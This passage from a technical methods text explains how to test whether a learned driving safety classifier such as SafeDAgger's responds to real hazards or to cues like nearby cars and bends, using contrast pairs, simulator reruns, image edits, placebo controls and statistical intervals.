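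These faults can occur together. SafeDAgger certainly has the first, which follows from a formula that leaves out the brake. Zhang and Cho report no counts of frames by cue and no accuracy within groups, so whether the other two are present is unknown. Anyone who reruns their simulation could fill in the cue-by-label table from the variables they recorded, but the cue-by-hazard table needs new driving and probably new frames.

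## Building frames where the cue and the hazard come apart

Ordinary driving produces many frames with harmless cars, but few with a hazard on an empty straight road and almost no pairs that differ only in whether a car is present. A tester has to find or make these hazard frames and pairs. This involves choosing scenes for each combination of cue and hazard, getting them from recordings, a simulator or edited data, and checking that each frame has the intended combination.

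### Four combinations

Each cue can occur with or without a hazard, and so can its absence. The table gives scenes for SafeDAgger's two cues.

| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Another car in view, straight road | A stopped car ahead, and the driving network does not brake | A parked car on the shoulder, or a car keeping pace in the next lane |
| Sharp bend, no other cars | The network enters the bend too wide and will leave the road | A bend that the network takes cleanly |
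| Neither cue | Debris or a pedestrian on an empty straight, or a slow drift off a straight road | An empty straight, with the car in the middle of its lane |

A car detector and a hazard detector give the same output for the stopped car and the empty straight. Only the car detector raises an alarm for the parked car, and only the hazard detector raises one for the drift, so these two frames distinguish the two detectors. The test still needs the stopped car and the empty straight, because without them a classifier that always outputs "safe" would look perfect on parked cars, and one that always outputs "unsafe" would look perfect on drifts.

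Frames that test the car cue should show straight roads, and frames that test the bend cue should show roads without traffic. If the classifier raises an alarm at a parked car in a sharp bend, either the car or the bend could have triggered it. To find out which bends are harmless, the tester has to let the driving network drive through them.

Some hazards that occur without other cars or sharp bends make a fairer test than others. The classifier's only input is the driving network's features, and nothing in Zhang and Cho's training required those features to represent a pedestrian or a fallen crate. If the classifier raises no alarm at a pedestrian, it may be relying on cars, or the features may not represent the pedestrian. A slow drift is a less ambiguous test because the car's lane position and angle were among the network's training targets, so the features probably contain the information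 the classifier needs.

At 30 m/s, a car pointing 1° off the direction of the road drifts sideways at about 0.52 m/s. A 1.8-metre-wide car starting in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the edge of the lane after about 1.6 seconds, although the first image looks almost the same as one from a car pointing straight ahead. To collect such frames, the tester can start the simulated car at many small angles and offsets, hand control to the driving network, and keep the starts from which the network fails to recover. Adding a steering error after the network's output would be easier, but the fault would then lie outside the network that the classifier monitors.

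### Contrast pairs

Two frames from different roads differ in light, scenery and lane markings as well as in the cue, and any of these might explain a difference in the classifier's output. A contrast pair removes most of these differences by keeping the same scene and changing one thing.

A similar method has been used to test language and image-understanding models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to existing test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. They call the altered versions of an example its contrast set. On ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

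Gardner and colleagues also score whole sets, counting a model as consistent on a set only if it is right on every example in it. This exposes shortcuts. Suppose each set is a pair of frames that both show a car, one dangerous and one harmless. A car detector outputs "unsafe" for both, so it gets half of the frames right without getting any complete pair right.

The test for spurious reliance makes two comparisons, each of which needs its own kind of frame pair. The frames in a hazard-only pair, the equivalent of a contrast set, have the same cars and bends but differ in danger. In a cue-only pair, one frame has an extra car, but both are equally dangerous.

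Gardner and colleagues recommend making the changes without looking at a model's output, because the examples otherwise become biased towards that model's weaknesses. For driving, this rule applies to the safety classifier but not to the driving network, which the tester has to run because the hazard depends on it. They also warn that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near an example but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every variation. For example, a classifier that ignores parked cars may still raise alarms at parked lorries.

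### Searching recorded drives

Recorded frames come from a real camera and contain no traces of editing. They are a good source of harmless cars, because almost any city recording shows parked cars and cars in the next lane. If a vehicle has driven the same street several times, the tester can pair a pass that shows a parked car with one that doesn't, preferably in similar light.

Hazards are much harder to find. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study of programs that generate driving video, points out that widely used driving datasets consist almost entirely of drives that ended safely, partly because drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate. Accident videos from dashboard cameras fill part of this gap, but many accidents involve another vehicle, so these videos add more frames with both the cue and a hazard than frames with a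 hazard alone.

Recordings also have the same limitation as Hecker and colleagues' study, because the driving network was not in control and nobody can see where it would have taken the car. This matters less when another car is parked well clear of the road than in a close call in traffic.

### Paired runs in a simulator

A simulator lets the tester control both the cue and the hazard, and it is the natural choice for SafeDAgger because Zhang and Cho trained both the driving network and the safety classifier in one. The tester saves the state of the simulation, adds or removes one car, and renders the camera image again. Letting the driving network continue from each version then shows whether harm follows. The tester should run the classifier only on images from the saved moment, because adding or removing a car changes what the other traffic does, and after a few seconds the two runs may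 differ by much more than that car.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 200 short routes for the CARLA simulator, arranged in 100 pairs. Each pair has an ordinary route and a version with one targeted change, at the same place and in the same traffic. The changes include animals in place of pedestrians, obstacles that CARLA's standard scenarios do not contain, and roads completely blocked by trucks or hay bales. Seven learned driving networks succeeded less often on the changed routes, by an average of 22.8%.

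The unfamiliar obstacles are useful because they are hazards that don't involve another car. The most extreme is a wall across the road, which in four of five cases carries a full-size picture of a road. The four networks that Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed in detail fell from a combined score of around 100 to 0 on these routes, and several treated the printed road as a continuation of the real one. The wall is a clear hazard without the usual cues, but if the driving network's features represent an open road, a classifier that reads only those features has little information for detecting it. A missed wall is therefore weaker evidence than a missed drift that the classifier relies on cars.

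The set also contains harmless distractions, such as a construction site in an adjacent lane or a group of pedestrians standing on the pavement. These serve the same purpose as the parked car, but most are not cars, so a tester of SafeDAgger's classifier would need to add parked vehicles and vehicles in the next lane.

Hazard-only pairs need a change that makes a scene dangerous without adding or removing cars. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this by starting from a safe scene and looking for the road user whose behaviour keeps it safe, such as a car that waits at a junction. Where paths cross, the method scores each candidate by dividing its speed relative to the test vehicle by the difference in their arrival times in seconds plus 0.5. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a difference of 4.5 seconds gives a score of 2, and a difference of half a second gives 10. The method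 then alters the chosen road user's path so that both vehicles reach the crossing point at the same time, while all the other road users react as a learned traffic model predicts.

The long-horizon collision rate was 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier method. Most of the altered scenes still contained no collision, so a tester cannot assume that an altered scene is dangerous. Jing and colleagues generate paths seen from above, not camera images, so a simulator would have to render the images from those paths. Testers should judge the classifier on frames where the danger is already visible, because an image of a car that is about to wait can be identical to an image of one that is not.

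Bends need paired runs because a bend can't be deleted from a scene the way a car can. To change only the cue, the pair could be a straight and a bend that join the same stretch of road, both of which the network drives cleanly. To change only the hazard, the car could enter the same bend once in the middle of its lane and once a metre too wide, provided that the network gets through safely only from the first position. Changing only the speed wouldn't work well for SafeDAgger, since a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving.

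All these pairs come from a simulator, which is a weakness. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and describe robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road.

### Deleting road users from an object list

Some driving software works from a list of road users with their positions, headings and speeds, so a car can be deleted without leaving visual traces such as a shadow. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) used such deletions to test whether trajectory predictors, programs that forecast a vehicle's path over the next few seconds, react to road users that should not matter. The study is a close precedent for cue-only pairs, but it did not test safety classifiers, so its figures do not directly measure their false alarms.

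The scenes came from the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded drives by autonomous vehicles. Human labellers watched 20-second scenes and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced the autonomous vehicle at any time. Five people labelled each scene, and a single vote was enough to make a road user "causal". The threshold was set this low because keeping an irrelevant car does little harm, while deleting a relevant one can change the correct path and spoil the test. Most causal road users got all five votes, but 24% got only one, and a majority rule would have classed those as irrelevant.

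On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. They were also closer, at an average of 28.4 metres from the autonomous vehicle, compared with 49.4 metres for all road users. Roelofs and colleagues then made four altered versions of the data by deleting:

- all non-causal road users
- a random selection of non-causal road users, equal in number to the causal ones in the scene
- all stationary road users, whether causal or not
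- all causal road users

Each predictor outputs six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Deleting all non-causal road users changed this error by 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the predictor. These percentages count both increases and decreases. The average error rose much less, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres (about 5%) for the predictor with the largest relative change.

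The average rose so little because the error often fell, which surprised Roelofs and colleagues. It fell in 43.0% of examples when they deleted all non-causal road users, and in 42.7% even when they deleted the causal ones. A lower error is not necessarily an improvement, because the recorded path is only one of several reasonable ones, and a deletion that shifts the prediction at random will sometimes shift it closer to that path. For a safety classifier, the equivalent precaution is to compare the output frame by frame. If removing a car switches off ten alarms and switches on ten others, the total stays the same even though the classifier's output changed in twenty frames.

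The change in error depended on how many road users were deleted as well as on whether they were causal. Averaged over the predictors, deleting the causal road users changed the error by 0.145 metres, and deleting all the non-causal ones changed it by 0.131 metres. The two figures are close, but there were far more non-causal road users to delete. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers, the change for non-causal ones was only 0.051 metres, about a third of the change for causal ones. They suggest that nearly empty scenes may have been rare in training, and that some predictors used other vehicles to work out where the road was, even though they also had a map.

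A car labeled causal influences how the vehicle drives, but it isn't necessarily a hazard. For example, a car that the vehicle follows at a safe distance is causal but harmless. A tester of a safety classifier can use the votes to help identify cars that can be deleted without changing what a good driver would do, but still needs to check separately which cars are hazards.

The more recent *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) measures an object's relevance by how the driving changes when that object is removed. The study removes one object at a time from a CARLA scene and lets PlanT 2.0, a network that takes an object list as input, drive the scene again. This avoids relying on labellers' opinions but requires a new run for every object. SafeDAgger's driving network has no object list as input, so a tester would delete the car from the simulator's own list and then render a new camera image.

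### Masking and repainting images

If a network takes real camera images, the cue must be removed from the images themselves. Li, Chan and Chen (2020) did this in *Who Make Drivers Stop?* to find the object that makes a driver stop, a task they call risk-object identification. They train a network on driving videos to predict whether the driver will go or stop. When it predicts "stop", they mask one vehicle or pedestrian at a time in all the frames and run the network again. They take the cause to be the object whose removal most increases the network's confidence in "go".

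*DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021) presents an extended version of this method for finding causes, and its accuracy varied widely by situation. Averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how precisely the method locates the object, accuracy was 57.5% in congestion, 32.5% for crossing vehicles, 28.4% for parked vehicles and 12.9% for crossing pedestrians. The researchers suspect that the method tends to pick vehicles because detected vehicles outnumber pedestrians by about 17 to 1 in its training data.

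Masking one object at a time fails when two objects block the road together. If two pedestrians stand in the car's path, removing either one leaves the other, so the driver still has to stop and neither pedestrian appears to matter. Roelofs and colleagues give this as a reason for using human labels. The masking method hid this problem in the 2020 experiments, where the network gave high risk scores to every pedestrian in a group. Li and colleagues realised that these scores were too high, since removing one person should not have cleared the road. They suspected that masking one pedestrian also weakened the traces of the people standing nearby. When they painted each pedestrian out of the image instead, the scores fell, as they should have.

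The same difficulty affects the car cue. If a frame shows two parked cars and the tester removes one, the cue is still present, so an unchanged alarm does not show whether the classifier relies on it. The simplest solution is to choose scenes with a single car or remove every car at once. Testing every possible group of cars soon becomes impractical, because ten cars form 1,023 groups.

Current editing tools fill the gap left by a removed object with a plausible background instead of a black patch. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used one to remove objects one at a time from 210 front-camera images, which produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They compared the paths that Alpamayo 1, a recent driving network, planned for the two images in each pair. In 49.3% of removals, the network's best path moved closer to the one the human driver had taken. This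 resembles the surprising result in *Causal Agents*, but with camera images and a current network.

Their results also show why edited images need controls. Removing objects that covered more of the image tended to change the path more (correlation 0.25). Large objects are often near, so they may deserve a larger reaction, but removing them also disturbs more of the image. The ranking of objects by effect was also unstable, with only about 6% of objects keeping exactly the same rank over three runs with different random seeds. SafeDAgger's networks don't sample their outputs at random, so this instability shouldn't arise there, but anyone testing a network that does would need to repeat each comparison.

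To remove a car convincingly, an edit must also remove its shadow, reflections and glare. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) asked five people to rate three removal tools from one to five. ObjectClear, which can erase these effects even outside the marked area, averaged 4.61, while the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers still inspected ObjectClear's results and excluded scenes where traces of the object remained, such as red glare from a removed car's taillights. A classifier that reacted to such glare would appear to raise an alarm on an empty road.

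Adding a car is harder than removing one. *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited images and video from roadside cameras, evaluates removals by how well the edit reconstructs the road and preserves everything else. An inserted vehicle must also face the right way for its lane, have the right size and lighting, sit on the road, and be hidden where something stands in front of it. If an inserted car floats slightly above the road, the classifier may raise an alarm because the image looks odd rather than because a car is there.

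### Checking the frames

Removing a dangerous object doesn't always make a scene safe or free the driver to go. Li and colleagues give the example of a car waiting behind another at a red light. The car in front counts as the reason for stopping, but without it the driver would still have to stop for the light. In a simulator, closed-loop runs from each version of the frame determine whether that version is hazardous.

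A tester cannot drive on from an edited photograph to see whether a collision follows, and generated video is not yet a dependable substitute. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) compared generated video with simulated outcomes in CARLA and found that two families of video generators struggled to predict what would have happened after a different action. Generators can also show too few collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* gave two existing generators, Vista and GEM, frames from half a second before real collisions, and only 9% of Vista's videos and 12% of GEM's contained a collision. A tester who used these videos to decide which frames were hazardous would mark most of them as harmless.

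For photographs, a panel of human judges is a better option. A frame could enter the harmless set only if none of five judges considers it dangerous, and the hazardous set only if all five do. This discards the ambiguous frames. The judges also need to know what the driving network is about to do.

The tester has to run both drivers again in the edited scene, because an edit can change the driving network's behaviour and make a harmless scene dangerous. In *Fail2Drive*, a mailbox stood on the centreline without blocking the route. PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around it, which Gerstenecker and colleagues describe as risking a collision with other vehicles. An alarm there would be correct, even though the designers meant the mailbox as a harmless distraction. The tester therefore has to record what the driving network does in the new run instead of copying the hazard status from the plan.

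The tester should also rerun the reference driver after the edit, because the edit can change the deviation label. For instance, an added slow car can cause the late but harmless lane change that SafeDAgger labels "unsafe". Without the new label, the tester could blame the classifier for a fault in its training target. A rule-based reference driver reads positions directly from the simulator, so the tester needs to make the edit there as well as in the image. Otherwise, the driver would steer around a car that the image no longer shows.

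The reference driver can also show whether a hazard is avoidable. Gerstenecker and colleagues use a rule-based expert with full knowledge of the simulated scene to check that new scenarios can be solved. The expert succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. If the hazard definition requires an avoidable accident, frames where the expert fails too belong in a separate group.

A **placebo edit** changes about as much of the image as the real edit but leaves the cue in place. If the real edit removes a car, a good placebo repaints it as another car of the same size in the same position. Suppose removing a parked car switches off 30 of 100 alarms, and repainting it switches off 12. Roughly 18 of the 30 can then be attributed to the car's absence, and the rest may be due to the editing. Repainting part of the verge would be easier, but it changes a different part of the image, which may affect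 the network's output less.

Manalu and colleagues use the same reasoning for text. Their driving networks generate written reasons before planning a path. The researchers measure the effect of changing a reason's meaning, then subtract the effect of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. They also blank the cameras to measure how much the network's output changes when it has no view. For a safety classifier, blanking would give a rough upper reference for the effect of an image edit, although a black image is so unusual that the output may be erratic.

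Frames with inserted cars need a different control, such as a hedge or a container of the same size in the same place. If the classifier raises as many alarms for these objects as for the car, it may be reacting to any large object near the road.

Hazardous and harmless frames often come from different sources, and a classifier can learn to tell the sources apart. For instance, accident videos may come from cheaper cameras than routine recordings or have a different border around the image. Taking harmless clips from the same footage as the hazardous ones removes this clue.

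*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* includes a control for the look of accident footage. The researchers trained a new video generator on both routine driving and accident videos. It produced a collision in 86% of the accident scenes that began half a second before impact, but it might have learned only to add a collision to anything that looked like accident footage. To check, they tested it on 50 collision-free clips from the same collection as the accident scenes, and it produced a collision in 8% of them. On 100 clips from a routine driving dataset, the rate was at most 1%. The look of the footage may have had a small effect, but it cannot account for the 86%.

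This control does not separate the hazard from the cue. The harmless clips in the collection come from the earliest part of an accident video, when the other vehicle may still be far away or out of view. A program that responded only to a large vehicle nearby could therefore also give high scores just before impact and low scores in the early clips. To test a safety classifier, the harmless frames should come from the same run as the hazardous ones and also show a car at a similar distance, or a bend of similar sharpness, that the driving network handles without trouble.

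## Running the test and reading the result

Once each frame's combination of cue and hazard has been checked, the tester runs the frames through the driving network, reads the safety classifier's score for each one and counts the alarms. The difficulty is deciding what to count and how strong a conclusion the counts can support.

### Fixing the alarm threshold

The safety classifier produces a score between 0 and 1, and a score beyond the alarm threshold triggers a handover. This threshold is separate from $\tau$, the value of 0.0025 that Zhang and Cho used to label the training frames. Their classifier outputs two probabilities that add up to 1, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", so a switch that follows the likelier output has an alarm threshold of 0.5. The tester should use whatever threshold the car drives with. If nobody has set one, the tester can choose it on separate recordings,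 for example as the score that only 5% of harmless frames exceed, and then keep it fixed. Because the SafeDAgger paper codes its outputs inconsistently, it is also worth checking on a few obvious frames that a high score means "unsafe".

Choosing the threshold on the test frames themselves makes the classifier look better than it is. The same effect occurs with depression screening questionnaires, which also turn a score into a yes-or-no result. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew simulated studies of 100 to 1,000 people from pooled data on 44,503 participants and chose the best cutoff for each study from its own data. This overstated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire caught, though by less in larger studies. Levis and colleagues also describe an earlier study of another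 questionnaire, which found an overstatement of 7 percentage points with 100 participants and 1 point with 1,000. In its smaller samples, the best-looking cutoff ranged from 5 to 17. A tester who chooses a threshold on a few hundred separating frames could be misled in the same way.

### The four flag rates

The flag rate is the share of scenes in which the classifier raises an alarm. The results below are invented and assume 200 independent scenes per combination, with one frame from each scene and another car as the cue.

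| | Hazard | No hazard | Effect of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in view | 184 of 200 (92%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 37 points |
| No car in view | 70 of 200 (35%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 31 points |
| Effect of the car | 57 points | 51 points | |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a hazard when the cue is held fixed. Among scenes with a car, a real hazard raises the flag rate from 55% to 92%, or 37 points. Among scenes without a car, it raises the rate from 4% to 35%, or 31 points. The classifier therefore responds to something about the hazard that a car detector would miss.

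The bottom row shows the effect of adding the cue, a car, while the hazard stays the same. The flag rate rises by 57 points in dangerous scenes and by 51 points in harmless ones. The 51-point rise is the direct evidence of spurious reliance, because the car in those scenes poses no danger. The classifier misses 8% of hazards when a car is in view and 65% when there isn't one. Its false alarm rate is 55% in harmless scenes with a car and 4% in harmless scenes without one.

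This classifier responds to both the hazard and the cue, but more strongly to the cue. The car raises the flag rate by 54 points on average, and the hazard raises it by 34. The difference between these two effects always equals the flag rate for "cue only" minus the flag rate for "hazard only", which here is 55% minus 35%, or 20 points. With 200 independent scenes in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 10 to 30 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

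The comparison depends on which hazards and which cars the tester chose. A gentle drift towards the edge of the lane is harder to detect than a car that fills a third of the image, and more violent drifts might have had a larger effect than the cars. The 51-point effect of a harmless car is less open to this objection, because a good hazard detector should barely respond to a harmless car of any size.

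The hazard's effect is 6 points larger with a car in view than without one, but this doesn't show that the classifier detects hazards better in traffic. The 95% interval extends about 11 points either side of that estimate, so it includes zero. The sign of the difference also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of alarms to non-alarms, the hazard's effect is slightly larger without a car.

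### Requiring both results

To pass, a classifier has to keep its output steady when only the cue changes and change its output when only the hazard changes. The second condition is needed because a classifier that gives every frame the same output, whether "safe" or "unsafe", meets the first but is useless as a monitor.

Less extreme versions of this failure occur in practice. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines classifiers of handwritten digits that had been made insensitive to small changes in the image. For one of them, a mathematical proof guaranteed the correct digit on 87% of the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered images within that limit so that human judges saw a different digit. The classifier's answer matched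 the judges' on 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it covered alterations that should have changed the classifier's answer. Among the models tested, the more stable ones matched the judges less often on such images. Similarly, a safety classifier that gives no warning when a parked car appears may also give none when the car pulls out.

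The tester should write down the pass marks before running the classifier. For example, a harmless car might have to change the flag rate by less than 10 points, and a hazard might have to raise it by more than 50 points both with and without a car. The whole 95% interval should meet each mark, because a small test can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a test has only 20 scenes per combination, and the classifier flags three scenes with a harmless car and one without. The difference of 10 points is not statistically significant, but the interval runs from about −11 to +31 points, so the classifier could still be seriously biased towards flagging cars.

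A cue can have some effect even without a learned association, and that effect can be measured with a comparison classifier. Yang and colleagues tested irrelevant tags on models trained with the tag and on models trained without it. One tag that suggested web search raised needless searches on a set of math problems by 21.7 points in the model trained with it but only 1.5 points in a model trained without it, so nearly all of the effect came from training. On another test, a programming-style header raised needless use of code by 5.3 points in a model that had never trained with it. For a safety classifier, the equivalent comparison is a second classifier with the same design, trained on frames where cars are equally common among safe and unsafe labels. If the second classifier shows a 5-point effect, only the part of the original classifier's effect above 5 points is evidence that it learned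 the association from its data.

### Score changes within pairs

The flag rate treats a score of 0.51 like a score of 0.99 and overlooks any change that doesn't cross the threshold. Contrast pairs allow a finer measurement. For pair $i$, let $s_i$ be the score of the original frame, $s_i'$ the score of the changed frame, and $\Delta_i = s_i' - s_i$. The tester reports two averages over the $n$ pairs:

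$$\text{mean change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i, \qquad \text{mean absolute change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\Delta_i|.$$

The mean change shows whether the edit tends to raise or lower scores. The mean absolute change shows how much scores move even when rises and falls cancel out, as many did in the results of Roelofs and colleagues.

An absolute change can't be negative, so even meaningless fluctuations push its average above zero. The baseline is therefore the mean absolute change from the placebo edits.

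Averages also hide rare large changes. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted irrelevant road users from the scenes given to trajectory predictors, the error changed by 0.1 metres or less in most scenes, but by more than a metre in some and by up to 8 metres in a few. A tester should therefore plot all the changes and look at the frames behind the largest ones, which may show a particular type of vehicle or a faulty edit.

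Computing changes in log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, reveals reactions that are easy to miss in probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, a rise from 0.98 to 0.995 looks negligible, but the odds of "unsafe" roughly quadruple, from 49:1 to 199:1.

Another useful measure is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both frames right. Suppose the table's 200 dangerous and 200 harmless scenes with a car form 200 hazard-only pairs, and the classifier flags both frames in 106 pairs, only the dangerous frame in 78, only the harmless frame in 4 and neither in 12. It is right on 274 of 400 frames, or 69%, but on both frames in only 39% of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues found similar gaps in existing models. On the task of judging whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, a model with 76.4% accuracy on the original test scored 61.1% on the altered examples, and it got every example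 right in only 30.1% of the sets.

### How much 200 scenes can show

In the table, the classifier flagged 70 of the 200 hazards on empty roads, or 35%. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 29% to 42%. This interval comes from Wilson's formula, in which $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of scenes and $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

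The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives nearly the same answer here but fails with small samples and extreme rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated tests of language models with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one.

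A zero-width interval would be especially misleading for misses. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent hazardous scenes is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is an approximate 95% upper limit on the miss rate. Medical researchers apply this "rule of three" to drug side effects. A classifier that flags all 200 hazards in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says it also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the 200 hazards were slow drifts and the classifier missed none of them, its true miss rate on drifts could still be as high as 7.5%.

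All of these intervals assume independent scenes, and neighbouring video frames are nowhere near independent. A tester who took 30 consecutive frames from each scene would have one second of video per scene and 6,000 frames in total. Treating them as independent would shrink the uncertainty around 35% to about 1.2 points either way, although the test contains no new situations. The usual correction divides the number of frames by the design effect,

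$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a scene. With $m = 30$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the design effect is 27.1, so the 6,000 frames carry about as much information as 221 independent ones. Counting one result per scene avoids the problem.

The error can be large even in ordinary question-and-answer tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error for a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised it from 0.44 to 1.34. Even very weak correlations matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in a ranking on questions from 14 subjects, with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but the median design effect was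 1.88, and one pair of models had a design effect of 31.5.

Many driving scenes also share a track, so they are not fully independent. If all 200 scenes in a combination came from the three test tracks of Zhang and Cho, each track would supply about 67. A correlation of 0.05 within a track would then give a design effect of 4.3, making the 200 scenes equivalent to fewer than 50 independent ones. Three tracks are also too few to estimate that correlation reliably, so adding scenes from new tracks helps more than adding scenes from the same three.

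Pairing the frames makes the estimated difference more precise, because whatever the two frames share affects both scores alike and largely cancels out. By Miller's formula for paired results, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of the difference compared with uncorrelated scores, which narrows the confidence interval by about 29%. The calculation has to use the differences within pairs, because the two separate flag rates don't show how the scores are correlated.

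### Typical patterns

The four flag rates tend to form recognisable patterns. The percentages below are invented, apart from the row that repeats the worked example.

| Pattern | Hazard and cue | Hazard only | Cue only | Neither | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | The classifier is a car detector |
| Hazard only | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | The classifier passes for this cue and these hazards |
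| Both added | 92% | 35% | 55% | 4% | Each raises the chance of an alarm independently |
| Hazard noticed only with the cue | 90% | 6% | 8% | 4% | The classifier works in traffic and fails on empty roads |
| No response | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | The classifier is stable because it detects nothing |

In the fourth pattern, the classifier flags 90% of the hazards and only 8% of the harmless frames when a car is present, but on empty roads it flags just 6% of the hazards and 4% of the harmless frames. A test that used only scenes with cars would miss this failure. The pattern could arise if every hazard in the training data involved another vehicle, or if the training label was a measure such as time to collision, which is undefined on an empty road.

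The alarm threshold can also create this pattern when the classifier only adds the two influences together. Suppose the log-odds score is 0 when neither the hazard nor the car is present, and each adds 2. The score is then 2 with either one and 4 with both. With this same classifier, a threshold of 3 produces alarms only when both are present, while a threshold of 1 produces alarms whenever at least one is.

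The score changes within pairs show which explanation is right. If the hazard adds about 2 to the score both on empty roads and in traffic, the classifier detects it in both places, but the score on empty roads stays below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would then catch the hazards on empty roads, but it would also raise an alarm at every harmless car. If the hazard adds nothing on empty roads, no threshold will make the classifier detect it there.

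### Grading the cue

A car can be 10 metres away or 100, and a bend can be gentle or tight. Varying the distance and the tightness in small steps shows which properties of cars and bends the classifier responds to.

The tester can vary the number of cars, their distance and their closing speed separately. Five cars parked clear of the road pose no more danger than one, so a score that rises with each extra parked car indicates that the classifier responds to how many cars are in view. At a fixed distance, closing speed determines the time to collision, so a score that rises with closing speed is better evidence that the classifier detects hazards.

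Roelofs and colleagues graded their deletions of irrelevant road users in this way. The predictions changed more when a larger share of those road users was deleted and when the autonomous vehicle was moving faster. They usually changed less when the deleted road users were farther away, although one family of predictors was much noisier for distant ones. The dependence on the share deleted is the more worrying finding, because none of those road users should have affected the predictions.

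SafeDAgger's classifier can't pass the closing-speed test, because its single image doesn't show closing speed. If the two images in a pair are identical, the change in score is exactly zero. That is a limit of the input, not evidence about whether the classifier relies on cars. Distance is a fairer test for this classifier, and Zhang and Cho's data already include it for every frame. Testers can also use these distances to calculate closing speed for a classifier that takes several images. At 30 frames per second, a gap that shrinks by 0.2 metres per frame is closing at 6 m/s.

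The tester can use a series of increasingly sharp bends, all of which the driving network takes cleanly, and plot the classifier's score against curvature. A second series keeps the curvature fixed and moves the car's starting position outwards until the network begins to leave the road. The score should change mainly in the second series if the classifier detects hazards, and mainly in the first if it detects bends.

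A rising score in the first series can be correct, however. The hazard definition divides a continuous probability of harm at $p$, so with $p$ set at 5%, a bend with a 4% chance of harm and a bend with a 0.1% chance both count as harmless, yet a classifier should score the first higher. The tester can account for this by estimating each scene's probability of harm from repeated closed-loop runs, then plotting the score against that probability with a separate curve for each level of sharpness. If the curves coincide, sharpness affects the score only through the probability of harm. If the curve for sharp bends lies above the curve for gentle ones at every probability, the classifier is reacting to the bend itself. The same plot works for cars, with a curve for each distance.

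### What a pass leaves open

A pass applies only to the cues that the tester varied. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) make this objection in *ShortcutProbe* to all methods that group data by label and known cue, because nobody can list every property a network might rely on. Some shortcuts consist of particular pixels and have no obvious name. Their examples include models for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. A test that varied only the patient's age and sex would have missed this shortcut.

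The safety classifier in SafeDAgger could also have learned an unexpected cue. Zhang and Cho gave their tracks different lane markings and road surfaces. If the driving network happened to steer badly on one surface, the classifier could have learned to recognise that surface. Adding or removing cars would not reveal this, nor would varying the bends.

The result also applies only to the roads in the test. On a road unlike any in training, the driving network may produce internal features that the safety classifier has never received, and a classifier that raised no alarms near parked cars on the test tracks may do so there. Testing on scenes from new tracks and reporting those results separately gives some indication of whether a pass holds on other roads. Retraining either network calls for a new test, because it changes the features, the hazards or the classifier's response to them.

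## Looking inside the classifier for the cue

The tests so far use only the safety classifier's output. In the worked example, the classifier missed 65% of the hazards on empty roads, but the flag rates do not explain why. The driving network's features may not encode that a car is drifting out of its lane, or they may encode it but the classifier does not use it. Retraining the classifier could help only in the second case. Measurements inside the two networks can help determine which case is true, and they can suggest cues that nobody thought to vary. Tests on separating frames are still necessary because they measure whether the alarm goes off, which is what matters on the road.

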